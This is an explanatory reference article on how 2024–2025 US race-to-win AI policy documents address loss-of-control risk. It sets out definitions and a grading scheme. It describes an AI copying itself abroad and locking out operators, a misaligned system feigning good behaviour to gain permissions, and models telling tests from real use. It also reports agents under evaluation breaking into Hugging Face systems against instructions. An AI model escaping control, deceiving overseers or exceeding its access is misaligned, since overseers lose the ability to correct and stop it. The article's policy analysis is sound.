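# Loss-of-Control Risk in United States Race-to-Win AI Policy, 2024–2025

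## The race to build advanced AI and the documents that shaped it

Race-to-win AI policy is government policy that mainly aims to gain or keep a country's lead in advanced artificial intelligence. For the United States, the main rival is China. Between June 2024 and July 2025, the idea appeared in a widely read series of essays, then in the annual report of a commission that advises Congress, and then in the White House's plan for AI.

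Critics of the race doubt that anybody can win it. They worry about loss of control, in which an AI system might act in ways that no one, including its builder, could correct or stop. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) take this worry furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, including the winners of the race. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, condenses their argument to the claim that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

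So the two camps disagree about more than speed. If the builder may not control what it builds, what does winning mean?

### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Cognitive tasks are work with information, such as programming or analyzing data, as opposed to physical work. A chess program that beats every human is still far from AGI, because it can only play chess.

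Definitions of AGI vary widely. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites a scheme from Google DeepMind researchers that calls a system "competent AGI" once it matches the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) surveys many definitions, including one from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, who use the term for AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. A politician who promises to reach AGI first could therefore mean that the country will have something like a very large supply of competent office workers, or that it will have a system that outperforms every expert it employs.

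The race may also have no clear finish line. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the capabilities of models like ChatGPT as "jagged". Measured on a framework of ten cognitive domains, they do well at mathematics and general knowledge but badly at long-term memory. Because progress is so uneven, rivals could argue for a long time over whether anyone had reached the finish line.

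Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The usual reference is a 1997 passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reproduced on the online forum LessWrong, which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* adds that such a system could set its own goals. The paper also describes how AGI could lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. An AI that can do any intellectual task can do AI research, which yields a better AI, which does better research. There is dispute over whether this process would take weeks or decades, or stall. If it were fast, the country that reached AGI would have little time to decide whether it also wanted superintelligence.

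Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is separate from capability, so a system can become far more capable without becoming better aligned. Bengio and colleagues treat capabilities as what a system can do and alignment as its propensity to use them in line with human intentions, values or norms. They note that these humans may be the developer, the user or society as a whole.

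Alignment is difficult partly because of how developers make these systems. They do not write the behavior in line by line. They train a model on examples and adjust its internal numbers, over and over, until its outputs score well. Bengio and colleagues list two ways in which this can go wrong:

- The developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want, as when a model learns to pass the test instead of doing the job. The technical name is goal misspecification.
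- The model may pick up a goal that fits all its training examples and then comes apart from the intended one in a new situation. This is goal misgeneralization.

Testing should catch both, but Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior afterward.

The word "alignment" also has a narrower use. Under the first concept in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks users give it. An official who asks for reliable AI and a researcher who fears a superintelligence with its own goals can both say "alignment" and mean different problems.

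### Why a lead in AI came to count as national power

Part of the answer is China's conduct, as Washington understood it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* described a Chinese strategy of using technology to modernize the military quickly and expand political surveillance at home. It listed AI, along with semiconductors, robotics and advanced batteries, among the sectors Beijing was subsidizing to achieve self-sufficiency and global dominance. It also attributed to China the goal of displacing the United States as the leading global power. Anyone who accepts this account will find it hard to treat AI as an ordinary industry.

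The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gives a more general reason, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race. An ecosystem here means the chips, data centers, models and applications that work together, and its power comes from others depending on it. A foreign ministry that runs its services on American models needs American hardware and updates, and will probably follow American technical standards too. The White House's summary page for the plan therefore treats exports as part of the race and proposes to turn the existing American lead into "an enduring global alliance". In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), Cameron Kerry warned that selling American AI only as a complete package could heighten foreign concern about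 relying on it.

A lead in the size of an AI ecosystem is a matter of degree, and the country with the second-largest ecosystem still benefits a good deal from it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more drastic argument in 2024. In his view, if AI can take over AI research, a lead of months might grow into a decisive advantage, large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Second place would then be worth very little. The Commission proposed a crash program to acquire AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. This proposal fits Aschenbrenner's argument better than the one about ecosystems, because governments do not usually launch such programs to gain market share.

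Aschenbrenner's argument has a difficulty that does not arise for ecosystems, because an AI that could overpower every rival state is also one that its owner needs to be able to control. Alignment therefore matters more as the supposed value of a lead rises.

Once officials saw AI as a contest, they also began to see safeguards as a hindrance. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI had "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that tracks AI policy, describes President Trump's replacement order as a fundamental turn away from risk management toward removing regulatory barriers and securing American leadership. Vice President Vance warned at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", in a speech that Stephanie Pell quotes in the Brookings collection.

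### The sequence, June 2024 to September 2025

- **June 2024:** Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays that called AGI plausible by 2027 and urged the United States to reach superintelligence before China.
- **19 November 2024:** The Commission sent Congress its annual report, with the AGI program as its first recommendation.
- **23 January 2025:** Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register printed as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for "global AI dominance".
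- **23 July 2025:** The White House released the Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race".
- **16 September 2025:** Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out after the Commission's report and the Action Plan, so it would be unfair to read either document as a refusal to answer it. But their view was already public. Both men had signed a 2023 open letter, along with hundreds of other people in the field, warning that AI poses a serious risk of human extinction. Yudkowsky had by then been writing on the subject for about two decades, and *Time* put him on its 2023 list of the most influential people in AI. An official drafting AI policy in 2024 or 2025 could easily have come across the idea, though that does not show that any particular drafter had considered it.

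### What each kind of document can require

The Commission can only make recommendations. Congress created it in October 2000 to "monitor, investigate, and report to Congress" on the national security implications of trade and economic relations with China. For its 2024 report, the Commission held six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses, and all 12 members voted to approve the result, which gives it some political weight. But the covering letter describes the report's 32 recommendations as "for congressional consideration". The recommendation that Congress "establish and fund" the AGI program has no legal effect unless Congress passes a law and appropriates money.

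An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and it can set specific tasks and deadlines. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists each task in an AI order of June 2026 with the responsible agency and a due date. One committee, for instance, had 30 days to prioritize the cybersecurity of national security systems. Orders also have limits. In the closing section of Executive Order 14179, Trump told agencies to carry it out consistently with existing law and as far as available appropriations allow, and stated that it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court against the government. Orders are also easy to undo. Trump had already revoked Biden's 2023 order, and in Executive Order 14179 he told agencies to identify what they had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood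 in the way of AI dominance.

The Action Plan also directs agencies, but it relies on the president's authority over them and on separate legal acts to take effect. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that three executive orders accompanied it, on ideological neutrality in AI, exports and infrastructure. The plan also cannot provide the money or staff it requires. Raj Korpan noted in the Brookings collection that it gives the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, sweeping new duties, including support for trustworthy and interpretable AI. The same administration had canceled more than 1,600 of the foundation's active grants. An item in the plan is therefore good evidence of what the White House wanted, but weaker evidence that anyone did the work.

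None of the five items in the sequence is a statute, and they did not require any AI company to build faster or to stop. A statute, which Congress passes and the president normally signs, binds agencies, companies and later presidents until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

### "Super Intelligence" in federal usage since September 2026

A later order has made federal terms for AI easy to misread. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory papers. The order defines the new term using the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*),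 which would seem to include spam filters.

The executive order changes only the name used for AI. Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording and that the order does not change the scope of federal law. Trump had to ask his science adviser for draft legislation to go further, because a president cannot amend a statute by executive order.

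Agencies have followed the instruction unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that calls an agreement on AI supply chains the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The older meaning, AI beyond human ability, survives outside the executive branch. Senator Bernie Sanders used it when he called for a ban on superintelligence in December 2026. The new usage does not affect the 2024 and 2025 documents, which predate the order, but readers of any federal text from October 2026 onward need to check whether "Super Intelligence" has the older meaning.

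The statutory definition describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Trump used it in January 2025, in the order that commissioned the Action Plan, and again in September 2026. The definition assumes that people set the system's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that people can, and they fear a system whose objectives no human defined, or at least none that anyone meant to give it. The phrase is standard legal wording, so it would be a mistake to read much intention into it. A lawyer could also fairly argue that a system trained toward a human-chosen target still falls under the definition after its behavior has drifted.

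## What loss of control means and how to tell whether a document addresses it

Researchers and governments do not agree on what counts as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define it narrowly, as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems act "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". Both conditions must hold, so a company has not lost control in this sense if its AI agent starts sending emails that nobody asked for and an engineer stops it by revoking its password.

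The wording of the second half changed in 2026. The previous year's edition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), had "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording includes cases where people know how to regain control but can hardly bear to do it, for example because it means switching off the data centers that run a country's banks and hospitals. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases a scheme for emergency response on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". A government can prepare for a costly recovery, for example by deciding in advance who may order a shutdown. If recovery is impossible, only precautions taken beforehand can help. The paper adds that humanity would not always go extinct in that case, but could survive in a marginal position with no prospect of leaving it.

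Bengio and colleagues think loss of control requires an AI system that is able to undermine human control, has a tendency to do so, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. In February 2026, they judged that existing systems showed early signs of the necessary abilities, but not enough to enable loss of control. They also report that experts disagree widely. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

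That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before people stopped them. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three conditions had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel uses a broader definition, which counts it as loss of control whenever people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI that acts on its own. The incident comes close to meeting this definition. It probably doesn't meet the safety report's, because people stopped the agents.

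Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that this was a failure of corporate oversight and that calling it "loss of control" draws attention away from the company's liability. Both descriptions could be true, since OpenAI may have left a security gap and its agents may have exploited it against instructions. The panel itself said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

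Some lawmakers define the term more broadly still. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a study for Apollo Research, quote a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal under which it is enough for a system to deviate from its operators' rules or to act beyond the scope they intended. A chatbot that gives medical advice after its operator told it not to would apparently qualify. Stix and colleagues warn that, without a clear definition, people may cry wolf over minor events and make the serious risk look fanciful. They suggest three degrees:

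- A deviation does some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction.

Bengio and colleagues' definition excludes deviations. It covers strict loss of control and the costliest bounded cases.

### Sudden and gradual loss

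Loss of control could happen suddenly, for example if an AI system copied itself to servers abroad overnight and locked out the people who run it. It could also happen gradually, if a government handed AI routine decisions and then harder ones, until its staff no longer knew how to run a tax office or a power grid without it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes the gradual course as more likely, with models gaining influence across social, economic and decision-making domains.

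A slow loss of control can be active or passive. Bengio and colleagues call a loss active if AI systems undermine human control, and passive if people give up control by relying too much on AI. An active loss can take years, for example if a misaligned system behaves well to collect more and more permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both kinds and notes that people could also cause a loss deliberately, by releasing AI systems that are highly capable of acting on their own.

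Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about active loss of control. Passive loss is harder to find in a policy document, because drafters may describe it as successful adoption. A plan to put AI into every agency could be a step toward passive loss or a sensible way to shorten wait times, and the text alone may not show which.

### When no nation is in control

The word "anyone" in the definition includes governments. When a single system malfunctions, its owner can still switch it off, a court can order the owner to do so, and the police can enter the data center if the owner refuses. A system is outside anyone's control only if all of these measures fail and no foreign government can stop it either. An American superintelligence that the US government could not stop but the Chinese government easily could would not meet the definition.

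The UN panel warned that a local failure could spread across borders and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Two days later, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* said the Council faced a threat "that none of its members would choose". This is unusual, because a threat to one member often serves the interests of another.

### Misuse, malfunction, theft and rule by a few

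Several other dangers look like loss of control from a distance. They differ in whether anybody can still correct or stop the system.

In misuse, the user still has control. If a criminal asks an AI model for software that locks a hospital's files and the model writes it, the criminal could call off the attack even though the hospital cannot stop it.

In an ordinary malfunction, an AI system fails to do what its owner wants, but the owner still controls it. For example, a power company's AI system might misread the meters and send out absurd bills until the staff turn it off. A malfunction becomes loss of control only if turning the system off no longer works.

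Theft by a rival state moves control from one government to another. Suppose foreign spies copy an American model and their army uses it to plan operations. The United States has lost something valuable, perhaps its lead, but the foreign army's officers still give the model orders and can shut it down.

Control by a small group is the easiest of these to confuse with loss of control, because for most people the result might feel the same. The heads of a company could secretly train a superintelligence to obey only them and use it to take over the government. Everybody else would be powerless, but the system would be doing what its developers intended. Better methods for making AI obedient would reduce the risk of losing control and might make this kind of takeover easier, so a policy that deals with one danger may do nothing about the other.

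A stolen model is harder to classify if the thieves cannot control it either. For example, they might remove the developer's monitoring to run the model on their own servers. The model might then copy itself elsewhere and block their attempts to shut it down. The case begins as theft and becomes loss of control once the thieves can no longer stop the model and nobody else can without extreme losses. The developer may still control its own copy.

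Better security would have prevented this disaster, so a program against espionage does address one route to loss of control. But the developer might have lost control of the same model without any theft. A call to guard models against spies therefore counts as addressing loss of control only if its drafters recognize that whoever holds the model may be unable to control it.

### Four grades for policy documents

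A document can address loss of control to varying degrees. The four grades in the table are this reference's own, based on Bengio and colleagues' definition. The sentences in the last column are invented.

| Grade | Criterion | A sentence that would earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The drafters neither name nor describe the risk. | "The United States must build AGI before its rivals do." |
| Translated | The drafters mention technical causes of the risk, but as a problem of reliability or security. | "Soldiers need AI systems that behave predictably, so the Pentagon should fund research on how models work." |
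| Acknowledged | The drafters name the risk or describe it in other words. | "A very advanced system might escape its developer's control." |
| Acted on | The drafters also attach an agency, a test, a budget or a stopping rule to the risk. | "The Commerce Department shall test whether new models can evade shutdown." |

The Commission's 2024 report gets the grade "absent", and the Action Plan gets "translated".

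Searching for the phrase "loss of control" is not enough to grade a text. Stix and colleagues found that in defense documents the phrase can refer to an adversary gaining control of a weapon, and in aviation to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path. Drafters can also describe the risk without using the phrase, and they can acknowledge it without believing in it. An official who considers loss of control and dismisses it as science fiction has done so, and readers can then judge the official's reasons.

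Funding alone does not raise a grade, because the scale measures whether the drafters addressed the possibility that nobody would be in control, not how useful their program is. If drafters put a billion dollars into making AI more reliable but never mention that a system might escape human control, the grade remains "translated". The research might still help, since studying how models work internally could reveal a hidden goal even if the sponsor only wanted fewer errors.

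Two careful readers could also disagree about a single phrase. Suppose a plan funds research "to keep AI systems under the control of their operators". One reader might take this as an ordinary requirement for military equipment and grade it "translated". Another might argue that the drafters would fund this research only if they had some idea that a system could escape control, and grade it "acknowledged". The rest of the document may settle the matter, for example if the drafters explain what they fear would happen. If it does not, it is more honest to report both grades.

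### The Senate roadmap of May 2024

Senators had heard of loss of control well before the Commission wrote its report. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries on extreme AI risks. In 2023, Bengio told the Senate Judiciary Committee about the possibility of "loss of control", which he thought could emerge in as little as a few years. The same year, the United States, China and 27 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged such risks, so their collection shows that the idea had reached Congress and the executive branch, but not how common the concern was.

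On 15 May 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published *Driving the U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a roadmap for legislation that would keep the United States at the forefront of AI. Its members, Democrats Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, had held nine forums with more than 150 experts. They wanted federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year.

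In their introduction, the senators mentioned "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios" but did not describe one. They returned to the subject in the national security chapter, where they noted that people disagree about what AGI is. They encouraged Senate committees to define it, to "characterize both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks", and to develop a policy framework from the results. This would cover how likely somebody was to develop AGI, but the senators did not ask how likely a disaster would be if somebody did.

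The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group did not describe a system that people could not stop anywhere in the main text of its roadmap. A strict reader would therefore grade the roadmap "absent", since a doomsday scenario could just as well be a terrorist with an AI-designed virus. "Acknowledged" seems narrowly the better grade, because the senators asked about risks that AGI development itself would pose and treated the danger from adversaries separately. To address the danger from adversaries, they wanted a framework to determine when a system, "if acquired by an adversary", would be dangerous enough for the government to classify it, much as the Energy Department treats its restricted nuclear data.

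The roadmap does not count as "acted on". The senators supported funding for the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, but did not tie this money to AGI. Their suggestion that committees study the risk does not count either, because it sets no test or budget.

### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024, less than a month before the Commission's report, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Its aims would fit a race-to-win policy. It states that the United States "must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", and that the government risks "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it does not act with "responsible speed". Biden also ordered agencies to protect American AI from foreign spies.

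The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the memorandum's instructions to agencies. The closest wording is in an order giving the AI Safety Institute 180 days to pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models (general-purpose models near the cutting edge) before their release. The tests were to cover misuse, specifically help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. They were also to assess whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". Elsewhere, Biden listed "system autonomy" among the risks for the Commerce Department to assess, along with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. His definition of AI safety included "unintended behavior of AI models" as well as malicious use.

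The memorandum's phrase about carrying out malicious behavior autonomously could describe misuse, such as an attacker directing an AI agent to attack a bank and letting it act on its own. Someone who reads the phrase this way would give the memorandum a lower grade. Other parts of the text support that reading. Biden's list of topics for the institute's guidance to developers included weapons, cyberattacks, harassment and "malicious or improper use", but not autonomy. He also required military AI to stay within "a responsible human chain of command and control", which settles which people are accountable for a system but does not ensure that the system will obey them.

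Still, "acted on" is the more convincing grade, because Biden treated autonomy as a risk in its own right and attached an agency, a test and a deadline to it. An AI that can build and deploy other dangerous AIs is also close to what people who fear loss of control worry about. But the test covers only the first of Bengio and colleagues' three conditions, whether a system has the necessary abilities, and leaves out whether it tends to use them against its operators and whether its surroundings give it the chance.

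A grade like this benefits from a second opinion. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, tags its entry *National Security Memorandum on AI* for risks and governance strategies. A second editor is supposed to review the tags, but had not yet reviewed the thematic ones.

The testing order was also weak in practice. Companies could decline the tests. If the institute found that a model could significantly harm public safety, it was to tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but the memorandum gave it no power to stop a release. The 180 days ended in April 2025, three months into Trump's second term, and by then he had revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the memorandum.

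## AGI as a capability to acquire: the 2024 US-China Commission report

In its top recommendation, the Commission advised Congress to fund an AI that would outperform the best human minds at everything. The advice came 26 days after Biden ordered tests of whether AI models could carry out malicious behavior on their own. The recommendation is fewer than 150 words long and appears at the front of *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the third chapter of the annual report.

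### The terms of the program

The Commission wanted a "Manhattan Project-like program", which could mean a close copy of the original or only a similar urgency. The US Army ran the original in secret during the Second World War and spent about $2 billion on it. Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to the other members, described a fairly mild version to Axios in February 2025. The government would sign contracts with AI companies, and the executive branch would work out the details. Kuiken pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program had also relied on contracts with industry. The chemical company DuPont, for example, built and ran the reactors that made the Manhattan Project's plutonium. But the Army owned those reactors and was the only customer for what they produced, whereas AI companies have many other customers.

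The program would be dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" an AGI "capability". This is the language of defense procurement, in which a military department decides what its forces need to be able to do and buys the equipment. Acquiring a tank more or less settles who controls it, because anyone with the tank and a trained crew can drive it. With AGI, getting the system to do what you want is a separate achievement from having it on your servers, and the Commission mentioned only having it.

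The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, which makes it hard for them to commit to purchases several years ahead. With multiyear authority, an agency can make that commitment, and the company can borrow against it to build a data center. The Commission named no sum or number of years, but said the work should proceed at a "pace and scale" that fits the goal of American AGI leadership. It attached no conditions, such as requiring a company to pass a safety test before its next payment.

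The remaining clause concerns supplies. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a federal agency can rate an order DO or DX, and the supplier must then fill it ahead of ordinary commercial orders. DX orders also go ahead of DO orders, and the Pentagon reserves the DX rating for a small number of very urgent programs. For example, if a hospital ordered large transformers from a factory and an AGI data center later placed a DX-rated order for the same equipment, the factory would have to deliver the data center's order on time even if the hospital had to wait.

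Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped draft the Action Plan, explained the consequences of a DX rating that week in *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* (Ball, 2024). He notes that the rating does not let the government seize private property, but would put the government first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sells and for whatever else the project needed. Ball thought this came close to command-and-control power over a large part of the economy.

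The Commission asked for funding and priority, both of which would speed up the program, but it did not give anyone the job of deciding when to slow down.

### A definition with two thresholds

The Commission wrote that people generally define AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains". It added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different thresholds. An AI that could do the work of a competent lawyer, chemist, programmer or any other office worker, but was worse than the best specialist in each field, would meet the first threshold but not the second. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who criticized the report on the day it came out, said it is unclear what achieving AGI in this sense would mean.

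Read strictly, the definition requires both. The first threshold is then redundant, because a system that beats the sharpest minds at every task is certainly as good as people in general. On this reading the Commission was asking Congress to fund superintelligence under the name of AGI. In one respect it set the bar higher than Bostrom had in 1997, since he required superiority only in "practically every field". (He also wanted the system to be "much smarter", while the Commission would apparently have accepted a narrow win.)

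A more charitable reading is that the first half defines AGI and the second half predicts what it would become. People who expect recursive self-improvement believe something like this. But this reading makes the missing discussion of control harder to excuse, because the drafters would then have expected the system to become more capable than the people who funded it.

Either way, "generally" is an overstatement. Google DeepMind's standard for "competent AGI" is the performance of the median skilled adult. By that standard, the program might finish years earlier and with a much less dangerous system.

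The chapter describes a system that would "surpass" the sharpest human minds, but the Commission's online *Recommendations* use "usurp" instead. This is almost certainly a slip rather than a warning, though "usurp", which means to seize a position without any right to it, would fairly describe an AI that escapes human control.

### The evidence in Chapter 3

The chapter covers AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. In the AI section, the Commission compared where the United States and China stood in 2024 on four things AI developers need.

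| Input | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Leads in design; a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the chips | About five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the best logic chips |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 67 percent of the world market | The three largest companies had about 8 percent |
| AI models | Ahead, according to most experts | At least one or two years behind by most estimates, though some analysts put two models level with GPT-4 on some measures |
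| Data | Better quality and more diverse | More data on what people do online and in public places |

The Commission concluded that the United States led in most of these areas but worried that the lead would shrink. By one estimate, China's state-led investment in chips had exceeded $150 billion since 2014. Chinese companies were also getting around export controls by renting chips they could not buy. The voice recognition company iFlytek, on an American blacklist since 2019, was renting Nvidia's A100 chips through the cloud. Other Chinese companies were building on American models that anyone could download. The share of the world's elite AI researchers who worked in China had risen from less than 3 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2022.

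This is decent evidence that China wanted to catch up in AI, and some of it also bears on AGI, since building AGI will probably take a great many chips. But to justify a crash program, the Commission also needed to argue that AGI was feasible within the program's lifetime, that building it first would bring a lasting advantage, and that a government program would build it sooner than companies would on their own. It argued for none of these in the chapter, although Aschenbrenner had made a case for a government project five months earlier.

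The Commission judged that China was unlikely to catch up on its own in high-end AI chips at scale, at least with current technology. A reader could conclude that the United States had time to be careful, or that it should press its advantage while it lasted. The Commission added that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the chips that the commercial market needs, so a shortage might not hold back the Chinese military very much. But most of the military uses in the chapter are modest. Of almost 2,000 contracts that the People's Liberation Army awarded between April and November 2020, 119 appeared to be directly related to AI. The largest group of these, 38 percent, was for autonomous vehicles, which do not require AGI.

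### Control, alignment and safety in the chapter

Ball could not find the terms "AGI" or "Manhattan Project" anywhere in the nearly 800 pages of the full report except in the recommendation.

The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the chapter. "Alignment" appears once, where the Commission described how the Chinese Communist Party wants scientific research to follow Party priorities. "Control" appears often, but it nearly always refers to export controls or to the Party's hold over companies, data and the army. In one section, the Commission argued that too much political control could hold back China's AI models because developers have to train them on censored data.

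The Commission discussed safety in a text box on talks between China and other countries. It mentioned the AI summit that Britain held in November 2023, at which China agreed to a common approach to identifying and reducing AI risks. The Commission did not explain what those risks were, although the summit produced the Bletchley Declaration, which included a warning about control of AI. In the same box, it reported that an American official had invited China and Russia to promise that only humans would control nuclear weapons. Such a promise would be worthwhile because it would stop governments from handing that control to AI, but it would not address the risk of an AI system taking control.

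The Commission came closest to discussing loss of control in its pages on Chinese military decision-making. It wrote that Chinese officials may be reluctant to defer to AI, and that poor data and limited insight into the algorithms could lead officers to act on false assessments. "Absent" is still a better grade than "translated" for the recommendation and the chapter behind it, because the Commission presented these problems as handicaps for the Chinese army and never applied them to the AGI program it wanted Congress to fund. A generous reader could grade the chapter "translated", since limited insight into how an AI system works is one of the technical causes of loss of control.

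### Was China racing to AGI?

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*). Lovely searched the report for evidence of this and found none. China's 2017 AI plan does aim for world leadership by 2030, but the target that Lovely quotes is an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which he considers an ordinary industrial ambition. The chapter supports his finding, since the most recent Chinese policy it cites for AI as a whole is the 2024 "AI+" initiative, which is meant to bring digital technology into the rest of the economy. More recently, Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* has described Chinese developers as racing along "other axes of progress", partly because of the government's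 priorities.

Lovely also found technical errors, the three clearest of which are easy to confirm in the chapter. The Commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. It called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". It also wrote that generative AI models can "transmit algorithms into text", which is meaningless. Lovely was wrong that the whole report has 344 endnotes, since Chapter 3 alone has 626, but none of the Commission's references are about AGI.

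His most serious charge was that the Commission had called for a militarized race to superintelligent AI with no plan to control it. He was right about the missing plan, but "militarized" is debatable. Kuiken had ordinary contracts in mind, though the Pentagon would assign the priority rating.

One reader welcomed the criticism but thought much of it was beside the point. The reader argued that people can get the details of AI products wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously, and that a 2017 plan reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately want now. Lovely replied that such basic mistakes showed that nobody with relevant knowledge had read a draft. He added that a commission devoted to China could not document a Chinese race to AGI, which he thought was fairly convincing evidence against one.

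The reader is right about the errors. They do not refute the recommendation, but they are a reason not to take the Commission's technical judgment on trust. Lovely's inference about China is weaker than he makes it sound, because the chapter relies on hearings, experts and open sources, and a secret program might not show up in any of them. Still, the burden of proof was on the people who wanted the crash program. Both sides also agreed that an American call to race could itself persuade China to start, which is awkward for the Commission.

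Kuiken gave Axios a reason that doesn't depend on evidence that China is racing. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to count on intelligence agencies for a warning. This was a reasonable worry, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had by then released a model that impressed many American observers. But the same argument supports precaution in general. If lawmakers should prepare for a surprise from China without waiting for proof, they should presumably also prepare for one from the AGI.

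### Unasked questions

Ball suspected that someone had inserted the recommendation into a finished report to test reactions to the idea. Its style differed from the rest of the report, and nothing else in the document led up to it. Kuiken's account partly fits this, since the idea came from a commissioner and apparently not from the research. But all 12 members had voted for the report, so nobody added the recommendation without their knowledge.

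Ball mainly complained that the Commission had not asked the obvious practical questions: whether the government would merge the leading AI companies, who would choose between their different technical approaches, whether the many foreign citizens who work there could stay on, and whether the military would release AGI to the public or keep it. He also doubted that the United States would win a race run by governments, and quoted the analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build a gigawatt data center in six months and gather its scattered chips there if it decided to. Ball also doubted that ever larger models would justify their cost, but that doubt looks weaker now because models have improved a great deal since.

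Ball explicitly set aside whether a race would be safe. His objections would stand even if AGI were fully obedient, which makes them useful against the proposal. But it also means that one of the proposal's best-informed critics did no more than the Commission to address the question of control.

An Axios interviewer mentioned the fear that humans could lose control of AGI and asked how the commissioners had factored it in. Kuiken answered, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability," and said he preferred American democracy to the Chinese government "any day of the week". This did not address the question, because a preference between the two governments is relevant only if a government can control the system. He then added that there were "definitely risks along the way", which the country would have to confront and discuss.

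In that last remark, Kuiken did not dismiss the fear as science fiction, and he seemed to expect that somebody would deal with it. But he did not say that the Commission had considered it before making the recommendation, which is what the interviewer had asked. His phrase "along the way" also suggests a danger that arises while AGI is being developed, whereas people who fear loss of control worry mainly about what happens once it exists.

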